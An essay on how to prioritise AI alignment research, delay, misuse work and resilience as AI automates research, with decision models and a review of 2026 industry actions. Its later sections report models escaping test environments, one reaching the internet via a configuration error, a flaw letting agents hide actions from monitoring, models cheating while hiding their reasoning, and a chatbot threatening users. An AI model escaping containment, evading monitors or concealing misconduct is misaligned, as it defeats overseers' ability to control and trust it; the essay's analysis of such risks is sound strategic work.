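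## Choosing what to work on before AI systems can do most of the research

If AI systems will do most alignment research within a few years, alignment research done today may only save them a little work. But people will still have to align those systems, check their results and decide what they should study, so the value of human research now depends on its topic.

### The discount on work that AI can replace

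Suppose the chance of solving alignment rises with the logarithm of total effort. As Cotton-Barratt (2015) points out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the relevant work that anyone will do before the world needs a solution. Future work counts in x as much as past work, so a field with few researchers today may not be neglected if AI systems will do a lot of work on it later.

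Suppose, using invented numbers, that human researchers supply 1 unit of effort and AI systems later supply 99. If people can use all the AI research, the total is 100 units instead of 1, and a small addition to human effort is worth a hundredth as much as it would be without AI labour.

People probably won't be able to trust all of the AI effort, though. Let q be the share they can trust and use, so that total useful effort is 1 + 99q. The last two columns show how much each change adds to the natural logarithm of this total.

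| q | Value of a little extra human effort, compared with no AI labour | Gain from doubling human effort | Gain from doubling q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.40 |

If q is 10%, raising it to 20% adds about seven times as much as doubling the human effort. Human researchers would have to add 9.9 units, nearly ten times their current effort, to get the same gain. If q is about 1%, doubling q and doubling the human effort are equally good, because each adds about 1 unit.

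This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured q or knows how much AI labour there will be. The formula also counts untrustworthy AI research as worth nothing, but such research could be much worse than nothing if it persuades a company to deploy a dangerous system. Developers could make q look higher just by lowering their standards. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who used to lead grantmaking for technical AI safety at a large foundation, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that checking everything the AI systems do slows the research down, but not checking gives the systems the power to take over.

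The discount is also much smaller for a funder who isn't sure that usable AI labour will arrive. Suppose she puts a 90% chance on all 99 units being usable and a 10% chance on none being usable before dangerous systems appear. She should average the value of extra human effort across the two cases. It keeps 1% of its full value in the first and 100% in the second, so the average is 10.9%. That is about ten times the 1.1% she would get by calculating the value from the expected total of about 90 units.

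More than 90% of that value comes from the case where AI labour doesn't help. So if she funds work that AI systems could replace, she should choose projects that would be useful to people working without AI help.

### Whether human understanding multiplies AI effort

The calculation so far adds human and AI effort together. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people will instead manage AI systems that do the research, and that the amount of good research will depend on how well people can direct and judge it. Useful research would then be human understanding multiplied by AI effort. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, doubling human understanding would add 0.69 to the natural logarithm of useful research however much AI effort there was, so this model has no discount.

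One reader of the essay doubts that expertise in a particular problem will be the bottleneck for long. This reader would rather work on scalable oversight, which would help with everyone's problems at once by letting developers use stronger models without more risk. The essay's author replies that nobody can measure the risk scientifically, so "without more risk" has no clear meaning until there is more fundamental progress. The reader answers that a safety team can at least judge whether it is equally worried about two plans. That judgment is probably good enough for choosing between two ways to monitor a familiar model, but less so for a new kind of system, where the team's worries may be a poor guide.

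Another reader gets useful answers from language models only on topics they almost understand, because they can then spot a wrong answer quickly. This fits the multiplicative model, but it is one person's experience with today's language models. The truth probably lies between the two models. Understanding a problem helps people judge AI research on that problem but does little for the rest of the field.

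### Work that keeps its value

Work on aligning the first AI research systems remains valuable because no trusted AI will be available to do it beforehand, though weaker models can help. The order of this work also matters. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, recommends learning how to detect and reduce a model's awareness of tests before relying on tests of its alignment.

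Learning to check AI research keeps its value because it raises q. It's easy to produce research that only looks like progress, even without cheating. *desiderata of good problems to hand off to ais* gives the example of interpretability a few years ago, when researchers published methods that explained perhaps 40–60% of some behaviour in a model. The results looked interesting, but the parts that matter for safety may only show up once a method explains 99% or more. If AI agents had produced a thousand times as many such results, people might have been no better off.

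Some work takes calendar time no matter how many AI researchers are available. The Apollo post lists improvements to hardware and physical security, changes in an organisation's habits, and agreement within a company to use scarce computing power for a safety method. An AI system could draft a security plan in minutes, but builders would still need months to carry it out.

Training people also takes years, and it is most valuable if it teaches them to choose and judge research. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts research tasks by how soon AI will do them. Writing in March, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all clearly specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but expected no comparable change within 18 months in turning vague worries into precise questions. One such task is defining deceptive alignment well enough to write a test for it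 and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Africa expects decisions about which research matters to be the last work AI takes over, but admits that there is little numerical evidence about these harder tasks and that better verification methods could suddenly change the forecast.

The fifth kind of useful work is preparing problems for AI systems to solve. The most suitable problems have clear tests, divide into short tasks, and let many agents work at once. Agents need several good benchmarks for each problem, as in Anthropic's August experiment, so supplying them makes later AI labour more useful. The Apollo post also recommends writing detailed research proposals now and building automated safety tests that improve as soon as they use a better model.

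Its author expects that AI systems will make almost all of this preparation obsolete once they are as good as top human researchers. The aim is a head start of a few months or years, so that each new model can immediately help make the next one safer. That head start can be valuable even if nobody uses the same tools five years later.

Preparing a problem for AI systems is wasted effort if nobody assigns them to it. AI companies will probably direct most AI labour, so *desiderata of good problems to hand off to ais* suggests considering whether the companies' staff would find a research direction convincing. A slightly worse idea that a company will pursue with thousands of agents may do more good than a better one that it ignores.

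### Work that loses its value

Running standard tests on a new model, implementing a published method, and adjusting a training method until a score improves are losing value because AI agents already do them cheaply. Africa recommends that funders stop paying mainly for such work. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment cost about $22 an hour. A human team that spends a year on similar work may produce results that agents could reproduce in a week.

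There are exceptions. Companies need somebody to test the models they are releasing this month, and early results may show which problems deserve more attention. Doing research also teaches people to judge it, so a grant for a routine project could be worthwhile as training, but the funder should then consider how much the researchers will learn rather than how many papers they will publish.

Slow theoretical work is harder to classify. Each step may depend on the one before it, and it's difficult to judge whether the theory captures what matters, so extra AI agents would help less than they do with experiments. This is a reason to start early. But a theory that needs 30 years of human work won't be ready in time if dangerous systems arrive in ten, unless AI speeds it up. One discussion of the additive and multiplicative models recommends hard-to-automate problems that a few years of human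 effort could make easy to automate. On this view, people only have to develop the theory far enough for AI systems to make reliable progress on it.

### Ord's reasons to act early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one main reason to postpone work and four to do it early. The reason to postpone is "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing what will help with a distant problem. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research at the time was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. Researchers might be studying the wrong risk or doing something that others would have done anyway, and later tools might make the same work easier.

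Since 2014, the case for waiting has become stronger for work that AI agents will do well, because the later tools that Ord mentioned include agents that can do some of the research themselves. It has become weaker for most other work, because researchers can now experiment on capable models, whereas in 2014 they had to guess what advanced AI would look like.

Ord's four reasons to act early are:

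- **Course setting:** correcting a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement:** people who learn a skill early have longer to use it.
- **Growth:** early work can attract more people and money later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has many stages that people can't do at the same time.

Setting the direction of research matters at least as much in 2026 as it did earlier. If people choose a poor measure of honesty, thousands of AI agents may spend months improving models by that measure. People who want to build their skills still have reason to start early, but a doctorate that ends in 2031 helps only if human judgement still matters then.

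The argument from growth has changed the most. Ord estimated that an extra hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. If AI agents can do that work for $22 an hour, those hours are worth much less than he had reason to expect. Recruiting is still valuable if it brings in people with good judgement or people whom companies and governments will listen to. Saving money looks better than it did, since a dollar may buy far more research in a few years, but only if companies are willing to sell computing power when they badly want it for themselves.

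Ord was least certain about serial depth, and AI labour makes it matter more for some projects than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has eight one-year stages that must be done in order. If AI systems make every stage ten times as fast, the project takes about ten months. But if two of the stages involve building secure hardware and can't go faster, it takes 2.6 years. People can shorten the later wait by completing those two stages now.

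Ord concluded that early work should mostly build up the field and that direct research should come later. Cotton-Barratt replied that AI might arrive early, and only people working now could help in that case. In 2015 he compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using the median guesses of a few colleagues. They thought early AI was only 0.22 times as likely, but that present work would be 1.5 times as well targeted at it, and that the later problem would eventually get ten times as many resources:

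0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

In the first model, extra research aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as extra research aimed at later AI, even though early AI was much less likely. In a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, research aimed at later AI was about 50% more valuable. Both results depend on a few guesses that varied widely, so they mainly show that neither kind of work was obviously a waste. His early period ends in 2035, and many researchers now think AI is much more likely to arrive by then than his colleagues did.

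### How much time there would be

The case for waiting is strongest if people will have years to study capable research systems before anyone builds a dangerous one. They could then test their ideas on the systems that matter, with help from those systems. Today's models may differ from those later systems in ways nobody can foresee, so work on flaws specific to today's models may be useless.

But *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that existing models could occupy researchers for decades. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and nobody has worked out exactly why. Yudkowsky and Soares think the current approach to AI is a dead end for alignment, but that explaining such cases could teach us how intelligence works more generally.

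There may also be very little time later. In Wiblin (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan ...*, Cotra estimates that about 12 months would pass between AI systems automating AI research and the arrival of superintelligence that people can't control. The Apollo post gives three months to three years as a plausible range for the decisive period. If Cotra is right, the example project with two years of hardware work would finish too late unless somebody had started it beforehand. When Cotra gave the interview in October 2025, no company had said what share of its AI labour it would move to safety during those months, so they might include much less than a year's worth of alignment research.

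Ord expects slower progress. He told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that AI improving itself probably won't cause a sudden explosion in ability, though he takes the possibility seriously. His median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred.

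With a range that wide, nobody can simply wait to find out. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the uncertainty probably won't go away until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible. But he warns against funding only projects that pay off within a year or two. A five-year project might lose half its expected value because AI could arrive first, but if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a short project, it is still worth five times as much.

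A researcher doesn't have to prepare for every possible date at which AI could take over most of the research. Someone who can improve the checks on this year's agents should probably do that, and someone with a rare chance to found a new field can reasonably accept the risk that AI does it first. A funder, however, has to consider the whole set of projects. If nearly all the other money is going to work that should produce results by 2028, her next grant may do more good if it trains people who will still be useful in 2035.

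## Dividing effort between alignment research, delay and other protection

A low estimate of the value of alignment research is a reason to fund something else only if the alternative is worth more. The main alternatives are delaying AI development, reducing misuse and concentration of power, and helping institutions withstand damage and recover. Their effects depend on how hard alignment is. "Impossible" here means that no superintelligence that could be built would be aligned.

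| Effort | If alignment is easy | If it is hard but reachable | If it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| More alignment research | Adds little, because work that will happen anyway is enough | May decide whether people find a method in time | Can't produce an aligned superintelligence, but may convince people to stop |
| Delay | Postpones the benefits, but gives people time to prepare for misuse | Gives researchers more time | Prevents a catastrophe for as long as it lasts |
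| Work on misuse and concentration of power | Deals with the largest remaining dangers | Matters most if the research succeeds | Helps with weaker AI systems, but doesn't stop a misaligned superintelligence |
| More resilient institutions | Limits the damage from accidents and attacks | Helps people survive early failures and learn from them | Helps with weaker systems, and may help people keep up a ban |

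Work on misuse and resilience does most of its good in worlds where people keep control of AI. An optimist about alignment should therefore give this work a high priority, while a pessimist should consider delay first.

### Dangers that remain if alignment works

Some people who use an aligned system will intend harm. Developers train systems to refuse dangerous requests, but the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks such refusals won't last. He expects armies and some open-source groups to want systems without them. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to make pandemic agents.

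Nielsen's larger worry is that there may be a cheap, simple technology that could kill most of humanity. A superintelligence would help people find it sooner, even if people kept control of the system. He considers controls on equipment for making DNA, screening of orders for viral sequences, and ordinary police work. He expects such measures to work well at first, but doubts that institutions can improve as fast as the technology.

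Concentration of power gets worse if alignment succeeds. A government with the only aligned superintelligence would have a tireless workforce that never refuses an order, so it would need much less cooperation from its citizens. Laws on who may give the orders therefore become more important as alignment research improves.

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers problems that could remain after alignment is solved, such as the welfare of AI systems and animals, permanent mass unemployment, and moral mistakes that people never correct. It argues that researchers won't solve these problems within a decade, because many are philosophical and nobody can tell how much progress researchers are making. It concludes that a pause is better on balance. The case for a pause is in one respect stronger for these problems than for alignment, because AI companies are trying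 to solve alignment but mostly ignore the others. However, most people care little about wild animals or digital minds, and might not use the extra time to help them.

One commenter replied that a superintelligence with good enough values would solve the remaining problems for us. The author answered that researchers mostly try to make AI do what people want, which is different from making it behave ethically. Factory farming continues even though most moral philosophers think it is wrong, and an obedient superintelligence could make it cheaper.

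Großmann's main alternative to alignment is resilience. He gives the example of a small hacking group that can break into familiar systems but encounters one built on unfamiliar software. An aligned AI system could explain the software's structure, interpret its logs and adapt existing code. Each answer would be reasonable to give an honest engineer, but together they may make the attack possible. Better alignment would not prevent this, but quicker repairs and good backups would limit the damage.

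He also recommends simulating how groups of AI agents compete, monitoring AI's effects after release, and holding the people who deploy agents responsible for the results. If agents flood a public body with applications, for example, the developers and that body should respond together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people already need. These are good reasons to fund resilience now. But resilience works only if people survive a failure with enough power to respond, so it is much weaker protection against a superintelligence that takes that power away.

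### When a long delay beats carrying on

Suppose a government can either let AI development continue alongside alignment research or impose a long delay. The payoffs are invented, and 100 is the best possible outcome.

| | Alignment is solvable in time | It isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, with alignment research | 100 | 0 |
| Delay for a long time | 60 | 60 |

If p is the credence that people will solve alignment in time, continuing is worth 100 × p on average. That is more than the delay's value of 60 only if p is above 60%. A funder who is 95% sure that an aligned system could exist, but only 50% sure that people will solve alignment in time, should therefore prefer the delay.

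People dispute the value of 60 for a long delay at least as much as they dispute p. Continuing is better if p is above 30% when a long delay is worth 30, but p must be above 90% when the delay is worth 90. Somebody who expects AI to cure most diseases within ten years will value a delay less than somebody who thinks ordinary progress would do nearly as well a little later.

The figure also depends on whether the delay would hold. Suppose it is worth 80 if every country keeps to it and 20 if it breaks down, because less careful developers would have caught up. The expected value is 60 if the delay has a two-thirds chance of holding, but 30 if the chance is one in six. So two people who agree about alignment can still disagree about delay because one of them trusts treaties more.

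The other payoffs are uncertain too. If tyranny or misuse would make some outcomes with aligned AI worse, the average payoff from aligned AI might fall from 100 to 80, and continuing would require a credence above 75%. If people could often catch a misaligned system and shut it down, the payoff from misaligned AI might rise from 0 to 20. With the other payoffs still at 100 and 60, the required credence would be 50%.

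These details matter most to people with an intermediate credence that alignment is solvable in time. Someone with a 5% credence should choose any delay worth more than 5, and someone with a 98% credence should reject any delay worth less than 98.

### The case for stopping and the case against a pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is close to the pessimistic end. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, it calls extinction a live possibility and says that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until people have solved alignment. Someone can hold this position without believing alignment is impossible, and MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky, doesn't claim that it is.

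Großmann objects that MIRI treats alignment as something people can solve once, after which development can safely resume. If alignment needs constant upkeep, that point will never come, and a temporary stop could become permanent. MIRI could accept a lower standard for resuming, such as Carlsmith's, under which the first safe superintelligence helps with the remaining problems. But MIRI would have to explain how anyone could confirm that a system meets that standard.

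*We're not ready* takes a position between these. Its author would impose a global pause if the decision were theirs alone, and thinks even decades might not be enough time to prepare. But they are unsure whether a pause that some developers ignored would do any good.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, written in September 2023, argues that a pause would probably increase the danger:

- Alignment researchers learn by trying methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would leave them with models they can already align fairly well.
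- Chips would keep improving. If their performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it rises 16-fold in ten years. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train much stronger models, with little time to study each one.
- Research would move to countries without a pause or to illegal laboratories, where people would take less care.
- A worldwide body strong enough to enforce a pause might become a permanent tyranny.

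The argument about learning was strong in 2023 but is weaker now. Researchers could not have run the 2026 experiments in automated alignment research with GPT-4, and before capable language models existed, they mostly worked on theory that has aged badly. They would lose less from a pause that began now, because they would have far better models to work with, including agents that can do some of the research themselves.

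Defenders of a pause can partly solve the chip problem by including chip production in the agreement or by lifting the limits slowly. The essay argues that governments rarely act so carefully, and that even a slow release would leave developers with better chips than they would otherwise have had at that stage. On enforcement, defenders point out that countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without a world government, and have nearly eliminated the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Neither case is very similar to a pause, because refrigerator makers had substitutes for those chemicals and the states that already had nuclear weapons mostly kept them.

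In the discussion that followed, the essay's author also roughly estimated the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny if a global pause worked at about 30–40%. If a pause removed all the risk from misalignment, and tyranny were just as bad, a pause would be worthwhile only for people who put the risk from misalignment above 30–40%. MIRI could accept the author's estimate for tyranny and still want to stop AI development, so they disagree mainly about how hard alignment is.

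### Using a delay for research

A third option, which may be better than either continuing or a long delay, is to delay for a limited time and use that time for alignment research. Suppose the delay lasts ten years and removes 10 of the 100 points because the benefits arrive later. These figures are also invented.

| Option | Chance of solving alignment in time | Value if people solve it | Average value |
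|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, with research | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Ten-year delay, with little research | 52% | 90 | 47 |
| Ten-year delay, with plenty of research | 75% | 90 | 68 |

In this example, the delay is a waste if researchers do little with it, but if they do a lot, it is better than both continuing and the long delay, which has a value of 60.

Extra time may also be hard to replace with money. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, which its author no longer endorses, suggests that progress grows with the square root of spending. Doubling progress would then take either four times the budget or twice as many years. Raising the field's budget from $100 million to $2 billion a year would multiply progress by about 4.5, so five years of work would achieve what would otherwise take 22. The rule is only a guess, but it is plausible that a hundred new teams would duplicate some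 of each other's work and that some research has to happen in sequence.

A delay can make extra research funding more or less valuable, depending on how hard alignment is. The following figures come from the bell-curve model of difficulty with the wider spread of 1.5, assuming that a delay doubles total effort and a larger budget doubles it again. If the median difficulty is a thousand times the expected effort, the delay raises the chance of success by 1.3 percentage points and the budget then adds 1.9, so a pessimist has more reason to fund research once there is a delay. If the median is a thousandth of the expected effort, the delay adds 0.9 points and the budget only 0.6, so an optimist has less reason to fund more research after a delay.

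All of this assumes that researchers work as productively during a delay as they would without one. If a delay doubles the time available but halves what they learn each year, it gains nothing. A well-designed delay would therefore slow the training of stronger models while giving alignment researchers generous access to the best existing ones.

### Anthropic's plan for three worlds

*Core views on AI safety*, the plan that Olah's company Anthropic published in March 2023, divides his range from easy to impossible into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and gives the company a different job in each.

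In an optimistic scenario, existing methods are nearly enough. Anthropic's alignment work would then mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and the company might turn to the effects of AI on jobs and power. In an intermediate scenario, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods. In a pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic would collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that governments and others could stop dangerous systems. If alignment were nearly impossible but still achievable, people might halt AI progress while they did alignment research.

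Olah said at the time that the company's staff, taken together, considered every level of difficulty about equally likely. They put much of their effort into the easier scenarios because progress was easiest there. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%, for instance, is an excellent use of effort if nobody knows how to achieve a similar gain in the harder scenarios.

Critics replied that actions which make sense if alignment is easy can be dangerous if it is hard. For example, Anthropic says it needs to train frontier models because some problems and methods appear only in large models. Training them does little harm if alignment is easy, but if misalignment appears suddenly and stays hidden, every larger model is a risk, and Anthropic also puts pressure on its rivals to train their own.

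Anthropic can spread its research budget over several scenarios, as an investor spreads money over several companies to limit the damage from any one failure. It can't spread the risk of training a more powerful model in the same way, because the training happens in whichever scenario is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a certain model raises the chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points if alignment is easy and by 3 if it is hard but achievable, and lowers it by 15 if alignment is nearly impossible. If the three scenarios are equally likely, training the model lowers the chance of a good outcome by 2 points on average, even though it helps in two of the three.

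Anthropic partly anticipated this. It wrote that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist, and that people should act as if they may be in such a scenario unless they have sufficient evidence that they aren't. That rule is more cautious than the rest of the plan, but how much it restrains the company depends on what Anthropic accepts as sufficient evidence, which the plan doesn't specify.

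### Easy methods that nobody uses

Even if alignment is easy, developers may be in too much of a hurry to do it. Suppose a company needs four months to align a new model and its closest rival is two months behind. If the company does the work, the rival can overtake it by skipping the same work. Both might prefer that everybody take the four months, but neither can bring that about alone.

With more developers, it is more likely that at least one will skip the alignment work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that a good method exists in time, that five companies each have an independent 90% chance of using it, and that a single company that doesn't is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that all five use it is about 59%, so the overall chance of safety is 56%. Research that raised the chance of having a method from 95% to 99% would increase the overall chance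 to only 58%. A law that instead raised each company's chance of using the method to 99% would increase the overall chance to 90%.

An optimist about alignment could therefore have a strong reason to work on law, inspection and agreements between companies. Research can also help if it reduces the time alignment takes. If the method took two weeks instead of four months, the leading company could use it and stay ahead.

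### Whether alignment research can do harm

Nielsen thinks much alignment research increases the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers concerned about safety developed from the mid-2010s. Early chatbots were often offensive, and this method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most quickly adopted products in history. ChatGPT's success helped start a hugely expensive race towards superintelligence.

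He expects this to happen repeatedly, with companies making each new system behave well enough to sell, then spending the revenue on a more powerful one. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

Anthropic defends the same research in its 2023 plan. It argues that work on human feedback made later safety methods possible, that honest, cooperative models can help with further alignment research, and that companies will invest more in safety if it also improves their products. *AI pause will likely backfire* agrees with Nielsen that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, but draws the opposite conclusion, that a pause on capabilities would hold back alignment too.

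Both sides could be right about the causes, so the answer depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment, and that each month of lost time lowers that chance by 0.5 points. If the project brings dangerous systems one week closer, it reduces the chance by about 0.12 points and is still worthwhile, but at two weeks the reduction is about 0.23 points and the project does more harm than good. Somebody who thinks alignment is very easy or very hard would expect the project to add less than 0.2 points, so the harm is more likely to exceed the benefit.

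Nielsen's history of ChatGPT also doesn't show how much sooner the race began because of safety research. Companies had a strong commercial reason to make chatbots polite, so somebody would probably have found a way without the safety researchers, perhaps a year or two later. This reduces both the harm and the benefit of such research, since companies would have developed those safety methods anyway.

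Alignment research can also do harm by hiding faults. If developers train a model to avoid written reasoning that looks bad, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. The model would then look better, but researchers would have lost one of their best ways to notice problems.

The risk of harm therefore varies a lot between projects. A method that makes a model more pleasant to use is very likely to speed up sales, while a test that exposes hidden faults may slow them down. Research that keeps some tests out of training, so that they still work afterwards, is less likely to hide faults. A funder who takes Nielsen's argument seriously can still support alignment research, but should prefer projects that companies would not fund on their own.

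Nielsen suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in government and in defence against dangerous technologies. He thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always better. That seems too strong, because a misaligned superintelligence could defeat both governments and these defences. But his question helps to find neglected work, since companies have little reason to fund protection they can't sell.

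### What developers and governments did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. However hard alignment is, the change makes sense if one company's pause does little to delay dangerous systems. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause.

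In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatories, employees of the companies then asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that people may need the option of slowing down to gain time, and that no company or country can safely do so alone. Such tools would be useful under almost any view of how hard alignment is, except near certainty that it is easy.

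In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The company paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Eleven days is long enough to repair software and restrict a network, but not to learn how to give a model different aims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that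 year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly so that the prevention of risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The companies gave up little by endorsing it, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to any coordinated slowdown.

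Later that month, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they set in December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. These measures could make companies more likely to use the methods they have, but they don't give researchers more time, and an auditor can check only for faults that somebody knows how to find.

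Anthropic went further at the end of November by announcing a training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by then. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and was moving more than a hundred others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers and governments behave, so building it isn't like rolling dice with fixed odds. He still thinks a complete halt is neither practical nor desirable.

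Six weeks is a small delay. If dangerous systems were five years away and every developer waited six weeks, researchers would have about 2.3% more time. In the bell-curve model, this would raise the chance of success by about a quarter of a percentage point for somebody whose median estimate of the difficulty equals the expected effort. If Anthropic waits alone, it gains more time to prepare its own next model, but its rivals' models arrive no later.

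Amodei's proposed waiting period could have a larger effect. Anthropic is testing a rule against using a new frontier model to improve the next generation for 14 days after training ends, except for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large advance in capability. If AI research became so fast that a company would make four such advances in a year without the waits, the waits would add 8 to 12 months. That is about as long as Cotra expects it to take to get from the automation of AI research to an uncontrollable superintelligence. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could still use older models during each wait.

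In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the belief behind the plan, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate for superintelligence. He also thinks that by racing to build it, the company leads others to race too.

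| Action in 2026 | Belief that it fits best |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's February rewrite | One company's pause achieves little, however hard alignment is |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and people may need more time |
| OpenAI's pauses | Engineers can repair the most urgent faults within days or weeks |
| The White House accord | Known methods are good enough if companies apply them properly |
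| Anthropic's postponed training | Alignment is hard but reachable, and a little extra time helps |

None of these actions fits the belief that alignment is impossible or far out of reach, which would call for an indefinite stop. But the actions are only weak evidence of what the people in charge believe. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI postponed its sale. A company preparing for such a sale has strong reasons to keep developing AI even if its leaders are privately pessimistic, and also to be seen taking care after an embarrassing incident.

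### Dividing a budget

A funder who isn't sure how hard alignment is will probably want to support several kinds of work. Suppose each has logarithmic returns, so that every doubling of the world's spending on it does the same amount of good. The best division then gives each kind a share of total spending proportional to the good a doubling does.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a doubling is worth 4 points for alignment research, 3 for preparing a delay, 2 for work on misuse and concentration of power, and 1 for resilience. The ideal shares are then 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the funder becomes more pessimistic about alignment and halves her figure for research, its share falls to 25%, so even this large change of mind moves only 15% of the money.

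Most funders control a small part of total spending, so they should also look at how others spend their money. Suppose 70% of the total goes to alignment research and 5% to preparing a delay. With the original figures, the next dollar does about ten times as much good preparing a delay as it does in alignment research, even though research deserves the largest share overall. If AI companies keep moving staff to alignment, an outside funder should expect to find more of her best opportunities in work those companies neglect.

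The rule works least well for delay, because a treaty that leaves out one major country may achieve very little. Spending on preparations for a delay is easier to justify when it pays for something that would be useful even without a treaty, such as ways to monitor large computing centres or plans for which kinds of training to stop first.

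## Deciding how much to spend on finding out whether alignment is solvable

A funder can pay for research, pay for delay, or pay to find out which of the two the world needs. The value of information is how much better she expects a decision to turn out if somebody learns a fact before making it. By this measure, a fact has value only if it might change what somebody does, however interesting it is.

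### What an answer would be worth

Take the earlier choice between continuing AI development, which is worth 100 if people solve alignment in time and 0 if they don't, and a long delay, which is worth 60 either way. Suppose the government that has to choose has a 70% credence that people will solve alignment in time (another invented figure). Continuing is then worth 70 on average, so the government continues. If it could learn the truth first, it would continue in 70% of cases and delay in the other 30%:

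0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88

The truth is therefore worth up to 18 points. Nobody can supply it, since whether people solve alignment in time depends partly on work they haven't done yet. A more realistic test might expose half of the cases in which people won't solve alignment in time, and never give a false alarm. There are then three possibilities:

- People will solve alignment, the test finds nothing and the government continues (70% chance, worth 100).
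- People won't solve it, the test exposes this and the government delays (15% chance, worth 60).
- People won't solve it, the test misses this and the government continues (15% chance, worth 0).

The average is 79, so the test is worth 9 points. That is as good as research that raises the chance of solving alignment in time from 70% to 79%.

| Credence that people will solve alignment in time | Value of learning the truth | Value of the test |
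|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 16 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 5 |
| 60% | 24 | 12 |
| 70% | 18 | 9 |
| 95% | 3 | 1.5 |

Information is worth most at a credence of 60%, where the two options are equally good. At 40% the test is worth nothing, because the government would delay whatever the result. Even if the test found no problem, the government's credence would rise only to 57%, still short of 60%.

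False alarms make the test less valuable to optimists. If the test also gives a false alarm in 20% of the cases where people would solve alignment, its value to a government that starts out 70% confident of a solution falls from 9 points to 3.4. At 90% confidence the test is worth nothing, because the government would still be 78% confident after an alarm and would carry on. The result also has to arrive before the decision. A one-in-three chance that it comes too late would cut the original 9 points to 6.

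### What failure should do to a belief in solvability

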